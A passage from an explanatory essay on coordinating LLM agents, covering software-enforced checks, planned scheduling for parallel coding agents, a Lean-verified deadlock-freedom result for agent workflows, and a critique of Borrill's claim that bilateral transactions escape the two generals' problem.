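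Alternatively, the service that releases the vans could refuse any departure that doesn't cite the latest entry, and record every departure in the same log. Once entry 1 is in the log, B can't leave on the old plan without having seen it, and A can check whether B left before the entry appeared. A late read then delays the agents instead of letting B follow the old plan out of ignorance.

The coding experiments suggest leaving such checks to software, since agents with a shared file often failed to read it. Even that may not be enough, because in Khatua and colleagues' experiment the software put all messages into the partner's prompt, and many agents still worked as though they had never seen them.

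### Fixing the order of work in advance

Designers can also reduce how much agents need to know about one another. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as a scheduling problem. Before work starts, a planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents that will run at the same time. It also schedules changes to a shared interface before the code that relies on them.

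A proof can rule out some failures when agents have to exchange messages. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) have a designer write one description of the whole workflow, including who sends what to whom and who makes each decision. Their software turns this description into a separate program for each agent. They prove that these programs never deadlock (get stuck waiting for one another), and the proof assistant Lean checks every step of the proof. The guarantee also covers workflows that a language model writes while the system is running.

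Agents sometimes have to announce their private decisions to other agents. In one example from Bollig and colleagues, a planner decides whether a person should review a plan, and a coordinating agent later combines the result with any review. If the result arrives first, the coordinator can't tell whether to wait for a review or finish without one unless it knows what the planner decided. The software therefore adds a message that announces the decision. Bollig and colleagues argue that such messages are unavoidable in general. If agent A tosses a coin to decide whether to continue, and agent B has to take one step for each round, B can't know when to stop unless A tells it.

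The proof covers the pattern of messages but not their content, so an agent could still send a bad plan to the right recipient on time. It also assumes that the nth message received on a channel is the nth one sent. This rules out lost messages, so a real system needs acknowledgements or a similar mechanism underneath.

### Whether bilateral transactions escape the two generals' problem

Borrill (2026), in *What Distributed Computing Got Wrong*, argues that the impossibility results are correct but apply only to systems that send one-way messages, which is a design choice. He would replace messages with "bilateral transactions", which either complete at both ends of a link or fail at both. On this view, a completed transaction is common knowledge, so the generals don't need endless confirmations.

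If such a transaction existed, Borrill would be right that completing it would be a public event, because it couldn't happen at one end without happening at the other. But a transaction between two distant machines consists of physical signals, and the link can fail while the last signal is on its way.

The generals' problem then returns with the last signal. Suppose A completes the transaction when it receives that signal from B, but the link fails just before the signal arrives. B expects no further messages, so it can't tell that the signal was lost, and it completes the transaction alone.

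Sending signals in both directions at once, with each end completing when it receives the other's signal, doesn't help. If the cable breaks near A just after A's signal has passed that point, B still receives A's signal and completes, but A never receives B's signal and so doesn't complete.

Borrill's practical example is Open Atomic Ethernet, a network design in which every transmission also acknowledges earlier ones. The final transmission would still need another to acknowledge it. Borrill states that a transaction completes for both ends or for neither, but he describes no mechanism that ensures this when the link fails during the last step. He compares the transaction to swapping two values in a computer's memory, which does happen all at once. But memory hardware can put a single controller in charge of both values, and the two ends of a broken cable have no shared controller.

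A well-designed two-way link could still make failures rarer and shorten the time when the ends may disagree. When it failed at the wrong moment, at least one end would be unable to tell what the other had done until the link came back, like an agent whose commit coordinator has disappeared.
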